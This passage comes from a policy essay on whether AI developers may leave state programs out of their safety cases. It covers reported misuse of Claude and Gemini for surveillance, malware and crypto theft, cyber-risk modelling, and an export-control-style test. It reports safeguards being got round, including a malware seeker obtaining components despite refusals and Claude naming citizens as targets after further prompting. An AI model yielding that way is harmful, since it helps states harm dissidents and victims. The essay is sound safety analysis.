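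The ban stopped the consultant from using Claude for design work but did not affect the platform, which runs entirely on local models. A state may need a frontier model to build a system but only a weaker one to operate it. If an open-weight model could have done the same work six months later, Claude's contribution was to let the surveillance start six months earlier. That would still matter in a country where, according to the US State Department and Human Rights Watch, the security services have detained and abducted opposition figures and journalists.

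An intelligence service that can't build such a system may be able to buy one, which reduces Claude's marginal uplift. But vendors use frontier models too. In June 2026, Anthropic banned an account working for, or on behalf of, S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean surveillance company. The account was using Claude to build a platform, still in its pilot stage, that sorted social media users in Iran and the Gulf by location, background and political leaning, probably for government clients in the Gulf. The market is not limited to one region, since journalists found a brochure for a similar S2T product in leaked Colombian military files in 2023.

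If a vendor builds its product with Claude, a state that buys the product still relies indirectly on Anthropic's model. A weak state could gain from a frontier model this way without having an account or even knowing which model its supplier used.

### Iranian surveillance, reconnaissance and malware

Anthropic reports four Iranian cases, and its evidence of a state link is much stronger in some than in others. It calls a group with some connection to Iran "Iran-nexus."

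| Work | What the group already had | What Claude replaced | What remained after the ban | State link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance of Iranians by two linked units | Provincial offices, a shared case-file system and, by its own account, an identity database | Programmers and some analysts | The case-file system and at least one finished spying tool | High confidence that the units belonged to paramilitary or domestic security bodies |
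| Reconnaissance of US naval forces | Experience in building software for state systems | Analysts who collect and organise public information | Probably the targeting handbooks it had compiled | "Iran-nexus"; the same account built software for the state |
| Profiling of people in Israel and the Jewish diaspora, and disguising malware | A list of targets and an open-source tool for stealing passwords | Researchers and programmers | Unknown | "Iran-nexus", with no agency named |
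| Malware aimed at people inside Iran | Little that is visible beyond free accounts | Programmers and testers | Unknown | Iranian, with no state body named |

The domestic-security units are the clearest example of a mid-tier program. They belonged to an established organisation, and one of them claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year. That unit had Claude analyse more than 155,000 tweets, which produced a list of 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. The other unit, in Qom, relied on Claude for its engineering work. It built a browser add-on that posed as a prayer-times tool and collected people's identities from social networks.

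The two units shared no code or staff, yet each used Claude to fix the same problems with the central case-file system. Bureaucracy had probably held them back more than a lack of rare knowledge. An office that might have waited years for headquarters to improve the software could now do it itself. An open-weight model might also have been enough, since the programming was fairly ordinary.

The naval case shows that a model can do useful work without supplying secret information. The user compiled handbooks on US ships and personnel from public sources and asked for recommendations on targets, which a good intelligence service has analysts to do. Claude saved work, but its effect at sea depends on whether Iran's forces lacked such handbooks and had the weapons to act on them.

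Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from a user seeking malware aimed at people inside Iran, but the user still got working components by evading the safeguards.

Google has firmer attributions for two other Iranian groups, both of which it considers government-backed. One, TEMP.Zagros (also known as MuddyWater), had relied on publicly available hacking tools. In 2025 it used Gemini for research while developing its own malware, a shift that Google called an evolution in the group's capability. The group already knew how to deceive people and get into their systems, and Gemini helped it with malware, which it had usually taken from others.

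The group also exposed its own operation by asking Gemini for help with a script that contained the address of its control server and an encryption key. Google disabled the group's accounts and used the information to disrupt the wider campaign, though the group presumably kept some of what it had learned about writing malware. A more experienced unit would probably have removed the address and key first. Less skilled programs may gain more from a commercial model but also reveal more by using it, which reduces the net benefit.

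The second group, APT42, mainly used Gemini to write and translate phishing messages. It also tried to build a tool for searching personal data with plain-language queries, for example to link a phone number to its owner or trace someone's travel. The group apparently already had the data. Google disabled its accounts too, but that would not have deleted the data.

### North Korea's cryptocurrency thieves

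North Korea is poor, but its hacking program, which the FBI blames for the Bybit theft, is not weak. Its hackers could still have gaps that a model would fill.

In November 2025, Google described a group it calls UNC1069, which steals cryptocurrency by deceiving its owners. The group used Gemini to research how cryptocurrency works and where digital wallets keep their data. To make up for its lack of Spanish, it had the model write messages in that language, including excuses for rescheduling meetings. It also tried to get code for stealing cryptocurrency.

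Another group, UNC4899, often reaches its victims by first breaking into their suppliers. It used Gemini to write code, research exploits and improve its tools, apparently with web browsers and network equipment as future targets.

Google attributes both groups to North Korea with little hedging. It disabled their accounts, but the groups still had their hackers and other tools, and UNC1069 had a separate campaign that used deepfake videos of people in the cryptocurrency industry. Google judged that Gemini made UNC1069 more productive but did not give it a new ability.

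Almost any recent open-weight model can write a polite excuse in Spanish, so Gemini probably added almost nothing to that task. It is more likely to have made a real difference in exploit research, but there is no public comparison with what UNC4899 could do without it, and the evidence is a year old.

These thefts help fund the regime, so a model that helps hackers steal more could also help North Korean weapons programs that never use it. If a missile program is held back by a lack of foreign currency for parts, the stolen money can buy them. Testing only whether a model can answer missile questions would miss this effect.

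### Nine models of cyber risk

A few cases can't show where uplift peaks, because nobody selected them to represent each tier. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, took a more systematic approach. They modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, using the five attacker classes that RAND devised for its work on weight theft. For each, they estimated the expected yearly damage as

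number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The researchers estimated expected damage in nine scenarios, first without useful AI and then with attackers having full access to the best AI of October 2025. Expected damage rose in seven scenarios, most of all for phishing by amateurs. It fell for espionage by top-tier states and for criminal ransomware attacks on large companies. The researchers found no consistent tendency for AI to help weaker or stronger attackers more.

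The fall for top-tier states is partly an artefact of how AI's effect was estimated, so it is weaker evidence that they gain little than it first appears. Nine security experts estimated the effect for only one scenario. For the others, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five invented experts. In these roles, the model wrote that AI tools might mislead or hinder skilled attackers. It also tended to give narrower ranges than those in the no-AI estimates, which lowers an average even if the most likely value stays the same.

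The formula that the researchers use for quantities makes this easy to see. With a lowest value *a*, a most likely value *m* and a highest value *b*, the mean is

(a + 4m + b) / 6

Suppose the estimate without AI is 10, with a range from 1 to 100. The mean is (1 + 4 × 10 + 100) / 6 = 23.5. If a simulated expert then gives 10 again, but with a range from 8 to 12, the mean is (8 + 4 × 10 + 12) / 6 = 10. The mean has dropped by more than half even though the central estimate is still 10. Small drops also compound, so if each of the four factors falls by 10%, expected damage falls by 34%.

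The simulated experts probably underestimated AI's effect in general. Human experts also assessed one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, and expected much larger increases in damage than the simulated experts did, in some comparisons more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues call their numbers illustrative and advise against basing decisions on them.

Even perfect estimates would not show who gains the most, because the type of attack changes along with the attacker. The amateurs send phishing emails, the fourth-class attackers sabotage power and water systems, and the top-tier states spy. If AI is better at writing emails than at sabotaging power stations, amateurs will seem to gain more whatever their skill. The researchers would need to give the same task to attackers from different classes, and none of the nine scenarios does that. The scenarios also compare AI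 with no AI, so they can't isolate what one developer's model adds.

### What the study of 832 accounts measured

The largest set of real cases comes from *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026). Guru, Moix and Klein, who work at Anthropic, studied 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched each account's activity to a public catalogue of hacking techniques and gave it a risk score from 0 to 100.

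The score adds up three things: how threatening the user seems, how much the model contributed to the harm requested, and how serious the observed or potential impact is. Guru and colleagues add the parts because multiplying them would give a score of zero whenever one was missing. For example, a user who has built working malware but hasn't yet attacked anyone still deserves attention. The score is a way for investigators to decide which cases matter most, and Guru and colleagues say it doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

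Technical skill is part of the score, so it was removed before checking whether skilled users scored higher on the rest. The correlation was 0.28, where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 means a perfect one, so skill accounts for only about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score (0.28² ≈ 0.08). The number of techniques an account used was about as poor a guide, with a correlation of 0.27.

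Guru and colleagues conclude that the attackers who get the most uplift are not necessarily the most skilled. This may be true, but the score can't establish it, because only one of its three parts concerns the model's contribution. If each part is worth up to 33 points, a spy attacking a ministry might get 30 for threat, 5 for the model's help and 30 for impact, a total of 65. A novice who had Claude write almost all of their malware might get 5, 30 and 10, a total of only 45 despite getting far more help.

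The part that concerns the model's contribution has no baseline, so it doesn't measure uplift either. A program that Claude wrote counts as a large contribution even if the user could have got it from an open-weight model the same afternoon.

A weak correlation is also compatible with a peak in the middle. Suppose five groups, from least to most skilled, have gains of 1, 3, 6, 4 and 2. The middle group gains the most, but the correlation between skill and gain is only about 0.25, because the rise on one side largely cancels the fall on the other. So the 0.28 isn't evidence for or against the hypothesis, since many other patterns would give the same number. The average score at each skill level would be more informative, and a measure of uplift at each level would be better still.

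Most of the 832 accounts in the study used Claude to prepare attacks, for instance by writing malware. Only 54 used it to move from one machine to another inside a victim's network, and their average score was 56.4, against 46.8 for all accounts. The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues saw more users of low and middling skill working inside live networks, though they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. If the trend is real, weaker state programs are also becoming able to do work that once needed an experienced team.

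### Hacking needs less equipment than missiles

A hacking unit needs computers, an internet connection and a few people, which almost any government can afford. In the formula, *m* is therefore close to 1 even for a poor state, so the peak should move towards programs with little expertise.

Some evidence suggests that the least skilled gain the most. The NCSC expected the least skilled group to gain the most from AI in deception and phishing, and Murray and colleagues found their largest increase among amateurs. Anthropic describes a lone French-speaking activist who used stolen AI access to attack European political parties, media outlets and think tanks in the spring of 2026. The activist got inside at least 14 of 42 targets. A small state unit could presumably do something similar.

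But the activist had written a custom scanning tool and exploited a previously undocumented flaw in website software. A skilled hacker without a team seems closer to the middle of the range than the bottom. Google also says that AI resembles the standard toolkits skilled hackers already use, while weaker hackers can now build sophisticated tools despite limited technical knowledge. That ability helps a state only if someone there can choose worthwhile targets and use what its hackers steal.

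The most destructive attacks still seem to require more capability. The simulated experts thought that the AI of October 2025 could not yet help much with the sophisticated exploits needed to sabotage large infrastructure, but that a model able to solve every task in the researchers' two hacking benchmarks probably could. Models have improved greatly since then. A state that already understands industrial control systems but has too few people who can write exploits would be well placed to benefit. Mid-level programs may therefore account for the largest increase in harm, even if weak programs account for the largest increase in the number of attacks.

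## When is it justified to leave states out?

For decades, manufacturers have made a very similar argument against US export controls. They often say that foreign buyers will get an equally good machine elsewhere, so restricting sales only costs American companies money. The Congressional Research Service's *The Export Administration Act* lists high-performance computers, encryption and machine tools among the disputed exports. The United States has a formal procedure for checking such claims, and much of it applies to AI.

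### The foreign availability test

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs these controls, calls the manufacturer's claim "foreign availability". Under Part 768 of its regulations, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*, the claim has to meet four criteria:

- The item is available in fact, meaning that the country makes it or can get it from a third country.
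- It comes from a foreign source, outside US jurisdiction.
- There is a sufficient quantity to make the US control ineffective. For countries such as Russia and China, this means enough to meet their military needs, so that American exports would not add significantly to their military potential.
- It is of comparable quality. It must have the characteristics for which the United States controls the item, and be alike in function, performance, service life and anything else relevant to the purpose of the control.

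Some of the smaller rules are also useful for AI. A manufacturer should report how far the foreign item is based on American technology. Evidence that a country isn't trying to buy the item in the West counts towards a finding of sufficient quantity. By the same logic, a country that keeps trying to buy the American version is probably not satisfied with its alternatives. A manufacturer can ask for approval of a single sale on these grounds, but the department won't approve a series of small sales that together would defeat the control.

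The manufacturer makes the claim, and the government decides whether to accept it. The bureau asks the Defense and State Departments and the intelligence agencies for information, including on the country's military needs. An AI developer that leaves states out of its safety case usually both makes the claim and judges it.

Even if a claim meets all four criteria, the president can keep the control in place on national security grounds. This override lasts six months, and during that time the government must try to negotiate an end to the alternative supply with the countries providing it. The president can extend the override by up to 12 months if the talks are making progress. If the talks fail, the control ends. The bureau can also revisit any finding when conditions change.

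### A finding about chip-making machines

In July 2014, SEMI, a trade association for chip-equipment makers, claimed that China already had its own supply of a type of etching machine. These machines cut fine patterns into silicon for chips used in phones and satellites, as well as military radars. Silicon Semiconductor, a trade magazine, reported that the claim led to the first foreign availability assessment in more than 20 years.

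The bureau's staff visited a company in China that made such machines and a factory there that used one. In February 2015 the department decided that the Chinese machines met all four criteria, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2015). In May it made the American machines eligible for a licence exception for civilian customers (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2014 Plenary Agreements Implementation and Country Policy Amendments*, 2015). The control itself ended the same year.

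Eight years later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) put new controls on machines that etch with the almost atomic precision the most advanced chips need. Only members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls, could supply these machines, and China isn't a member. The 2015 finding was about an older generation of etching machines, so it gave no reason to leave the new ones uncontrolled.

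A finding about AI would go out of date much sooner. Open-weight models have recently been about three to eight months behind the frontier, and developers release new frontier models every few months. A claim that a state has an equally good alternative could therefore become false within a month.

### The availability argument about Fable 5

The US government and Anthropic had a dispute of this kind over a frontier model in June 2026. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the government barred all foreign nationals from using them. It had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied the same day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that the abilities in question were widely available from other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

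Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in the company's tests, many less capable models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same software flaws as Fable 5. Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit one of the flaws, and every model tested could do that too.

GPT-5.5 would not count under the foreign availability test because it is American, but Kimi K2.7 would. However, the tests covered only what one bypass had produced, not everything the model can do. Anthropic says in the same post that Mythos 5, which shares Fable 5's underlying model, finds and exploits flaws "more effectively than any other model". So Anthropic's availability argument was good for the reported bypass but would have been poor for the model as a whole.

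The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Bove (2026) reports that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, credited two weeks of joint work to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests. It is unclear how much the availability argument influenced the decision.

### Five conditions for an AI model

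With some changes, the export-control test can help a reviewer decide whether a developer may leave a state program out of its safety case. The developer should have to show all of the following:

1. The alternative matches the developer's model at the program's own bottleneck.
2. This particular state can get the alternative now.
3. The state can run it at the scale the work requires.
4. The alternative does not derive from the developer's model.
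5. Any remaining gain in speed, scale or severity is small in absolute harm.

If the answer to any of these is no, or nobody knows, the exclusion isn't justified.

The first condition corresponds to comparable quality. The bureau warns that one type of evidence is usually not enough to meet a criterion, so a benchmark score alone should not usually be enough either. The best evidence would come from having skilled people attempt a safe version of the program's hardest task, some with the developer's model and others with the alternative. Both models should have their safeguards off.

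The next two conditions are about a particular state, as the etching decision was. A Chinese model that isn't sold abroad is an alternative for Beijing but not for Tehran. Scale depends mainly on how many chips the state has.

An independent alternative is harder to define for a company than for a country. An OpenAI model is outside Anthropic's control, but to the Commerce Department it is not a foreign source. If American developers all cite one another's models as alternatives, each can conclude that its own model adds nothing, even if the models together add something. A reviewer should therefore ask for the comparison both with and without the other American models. The comparison without them matters most to a government that can regulate all the American developers.

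Distillation makes it even harder to show that an alternative model's abilities developed independently. Anthropic says Alibaba had more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 and used Claude's reasoning to help train versions 3.5 to 3.7 of its Qwen models. In Anthropic's experiments, distillation from a frontier model could help another model reach dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the exchanges contained little about those subjects. If that is right, Anthropic can't call Qwen's biology skills independent of Claude just because Alibaba asked Claude mostly about programming.

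The last condition is necessary because two tools of comparable quality are rarely identical, and a small difference can matter a lot if the weapon is deadly enough. Raman and colleagues recommend setting limits by considering how likely and how severe an outcome is, with a margin for uncertainty. Suppose a developer's best guess is that its model raises a program's chance of building a weapon by half a percentage point, but its tests are too small to exclude a rise of five points. If the weapon would kill a million people and the state has a 1% chance of using it, the best guess implies

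0.005 × 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 50 expected deaths

while the highest rise that the tests allow implies 500. (The numbers are invented.) A developer that wants to leave the program out should use 500 or run better tests. It should also decide what counts as small before it sees the result.

Gains in speed should count toward this condition even when the program would have succeeded without the model. Anthropic's proposed severity score for bypasses also counts speed. A bypass scores high on "capability gain" if it unlocks abilities that can significantly accelerate even experts, and low if widely available tools can do the same.

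### The conditions applied to three programs

In a hypothetical case set in December 2026, a developer wants to exclude three state programs from the safety case for its newest frontier model. The verdicts on whether each exclusion is justified rest on public evidence, and there is little of it for any of the three programs.

| Condition | Top-tier cyber service | Mid-tier biological program | Low-capability missile program |
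|---|---|---|---|
| Match at the bottleneck | Passes for expertise, fails for labour | Unproven | Not needed, since the bottleneck is hardware |
| Open to this state now | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Enough scale | Depends on its chips | Passes | Passes |
| Independent of the developer | Passes for its own staff, doubtful for open-weight models | Doubtful | Doubtful, but makes little difference |
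| Small remaining harm | Fails for sabotage, arguable for spying | Fails | Passes while it lacks hardware |

A state cyber service is the kind of program people usually have in mind when they say that states don't need the model. Its staff already know how to break into networks, so leaving it out is justified if expertise is the bottleneck. But the Midnight Blizzard operator used Claude mainly to get more work done, and a service can't hire a thousand more good hackers within a month. Its alternative for that kind of help is another model. AISI found that Kimi K3.1 Pro roughly matched Mythos 5, so a developer could reasonably argue for leaving the service out when assessing a model as good as the best of June. It would need new tests to argue the same for the best models of November.

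States are also much more likely to use cyber capabilities than biological weapons. Intelligence services break into networks all the time, so extra capacity leads to more break-ins almost immediately. If a service manages 200 break-ins a year and the newest model adds 5%, there are ten more victims each year. A reviewer might reasonably tolerate ten more cases of ordinary spying, but not one more attack that shuts down a power grid, so the developer would have to say which the service is likely to attempt.

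The biological program has a laboratory, money and competent biologists, but nobody who has done one important part of the work. It can easily download an open-weight model, and it needs good answers to only a modest number of questions, so a small cluster of chips is enough to run the model. But nobody has published a test showing that an open-weight model can replace the missing specialist as well as the best closed models can. Because the potential harm is so severe, the developer would need strong evidence that its model adds very little. The existing trials are far too small to provide that, so leaving this program out isn't justified on current evidence.

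The state's missile program has a few engineers but no reliable rocket motors and nowhere to test them. A model can write guidance software, but the state has little use for it without a working missile. The developer may therefore leave the program out because it lacks hardware, without having to prove that another model is just as good.

That exclusion could quickly stop being justified. If a friendly government shipped the program some working rockets, software might become its bottleneck, which is what Claude helped the group in northern Yemen with. The program would then be much more like a mid-tier one, and the developer would have to show that an open-weight model could write the guidance software equally well. Conventional missiles kill far fewer people than a pandemic would, but a state at war may fire them every week.

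### The case for leaving states out

Even where a state gains a lot, a developer might argue that its safeguards are the wrong tool. The argument has some force.

Determined users get around safeguards. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool. In a case linked to local security bodies in China, Claude refused to produce a report on suppressing unrest, but after further prompting it gave the user guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for "control". Anthropic suspects that no company can currently make a model that resists every bypass. A developer therefore couldn't keep a promise to stop states.

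Safeguards also burden legitimate users. For Fable 5, Anthropic deliberately blocked many requests that were probably harmless, and the filter it added in June flags ordinary programming work more often. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that removing knowledge about pathogens from a model's training data could also make the model less useful for developing vaccines. If filters strict enough to hinder a state laboratory also hinder thousands of hospital researchers, the harm could exceed the benefit.

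Controls aimed at states are especially hard to target. An essay for the Harvard Law Review points out that the June order cited a rule about military-intelligence users from specific countries, including Russia and China, but covered every foreign national. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans.

Governments have other ways to monitor and deter states. International inspectors can visit chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and intelligence agencies can watch laboratories and test ranges. A state has territory and leaders that others can threaten in return, while a small terrorist cell may have neither. Deterrence therefore lowers the probability that a state uses a weapon, which is one of the terms in the harm calculation.

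Tools such as treaties and deterrence work better for some programs than for others. The Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union secretly violated, has no inspectorate. Deterrence can't prevent an accident, such as the anthrax leak from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk that killed at least 66 people in 1979. It also does little to stop spying, which states do constantly. So a developer that relies on these tools should explain why they work for the program it wants to exclude.

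### What safeguards can do without stopping a state

Safeguards that can't stop a state can still reduce the harm it does.

Safeguards can make a model's help harder to get. In *Statement on the US government directive*, Anthropic says it aims to make bypasses either narrow, so that each one unlocks little, or very expensive to find. A rich state can fund the search, but its skilled staff then spend time getting past the filters instead of working on the weapon.

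Persistence also makes a program easier to detect. Suppose a team needs answers to 40 sensitive questions, each attempt takes an hour, and a filter blocks nine attempts in ten. The team will need about 400 attempts, which ten people could make in a week. About 360 of them will fail. If each failure has an independent 1% chance of leading an investigator to the team, the chance that it escapes notice is

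0.99³⁶⁰ ≈ 0.03

or about 3%. If the chance per failure is only 0.1%, the team escapes notice about 70% of the time. The numbers are invented, and a group that hides well could do better. But in the first case a filter that cost the team only a week would almost certainly have exposed it.

Safeguards can also limit a state to a weaker model, as they did with the researcher working on bird flu. Fable 5 does this automatically in cybersecurity by passing blocked requests to Opus 4.8, an older model. If the older model is no better than one the state can download, the state gains nothing extra from its answers.

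Finally, a company that watches for misuse can learn things governments don't know. Anthropic notes that governments and United Nations panels have traditionally uncovered weapons programs from recovered hardware and public sources, often after somebody has built the weapon. An AI provider may see the work while the weapon is still being designed. In the toxin case, the researcher asked Claude to help write progress reports and to keep the identity of the toxin and viral proteins vague, so Anthropic learned what the researcher wanted to hide from the reports' readers.

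Detection depends on keeping records. Anthropic now requires customers of Fable 5 to let it store their data for 30 days, which it says has lost it some goodwill. It has also promised to notify the US government quickly of significant patterns of misuse. These notifications help the government track foreign programs but do nothing about American ones, and they may not reassure other governments.

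Blocking state programs can also make them harder to monitor. After the 2022 controls on chip equipment, companies told the Commerce Department that foreign customers were "designing out" American parts to escape the rules. State programs might likewise abandon American models if the filters get in their way too often, and then nobody outside would see their questions. If the alternative model is much worse, losing the American one may still hurt the program more than losing that information hurts its opponents. If the alternative is nearly as good, a developer might do more good by working with the authorities to watch a suspicious account for a while than by banning it on the first day.

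### How to write an exclusion

A developer can leave a state program out of its claim that safeguards work and still monitor, ban and report the people in it. The developer should say so in its safety case, because readers may otherwise take "out of scope" to mean that it isn't trying to stop them.

A justification for leaving states out should describe the excluded program narrowly. "State actors" is far too broad, but "foreign cyber services that already develop their own exploits, for ordinary espionage" is specific enough to check. The description should also name the weapons or operations, since one state's programs can be in different tiers.

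For each excluded program, the developer should give its evidence for each of the five conditions, including the alternative, the date of the comparison and the task people attempted. It should also say which parts of its case are guesses. Some of the most important facts will be secret. A company doesn't know what a foreign weapons laboratory lacks, and its own government may not want to tell it. A government body such as CAISI or AISI could then make the comparison with classified information and publish only whether the exclusion is justified.

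The developer should next state the remaining risk, as a range if a single number would be misleading, and include it in the total residual risk alongside the risk from individuals and small groups. A rough range is better than none, even though a developer that writes "we estimate between 50 and 500 expected deaths from this program" will face hard questions about where the numbers came from.

If the developer expects somebody else to handle that risk, it should name the agency, because "governments" is too vague. A useful statement would also include what the developer has told the agency about the model and whether the agency has agreed to take responsibility. If no agency has agreed, the developer should say that nobody is currently handling the risk.

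The exclusion also needs an end date. Six months, the initial length of a presidential override, seems about right given how fast models change, though it may be too long for cyber operations. The exclusion should be reviewed sooner if the developer releases a model that does better at the program's bottleneck, the state loses access to its alternative, someone steals the developer's weights, or the program obtains hardware or staff it used to lack. It should also be reviewed sooner if people from an excluded program are found to be making great efforts to use the model.
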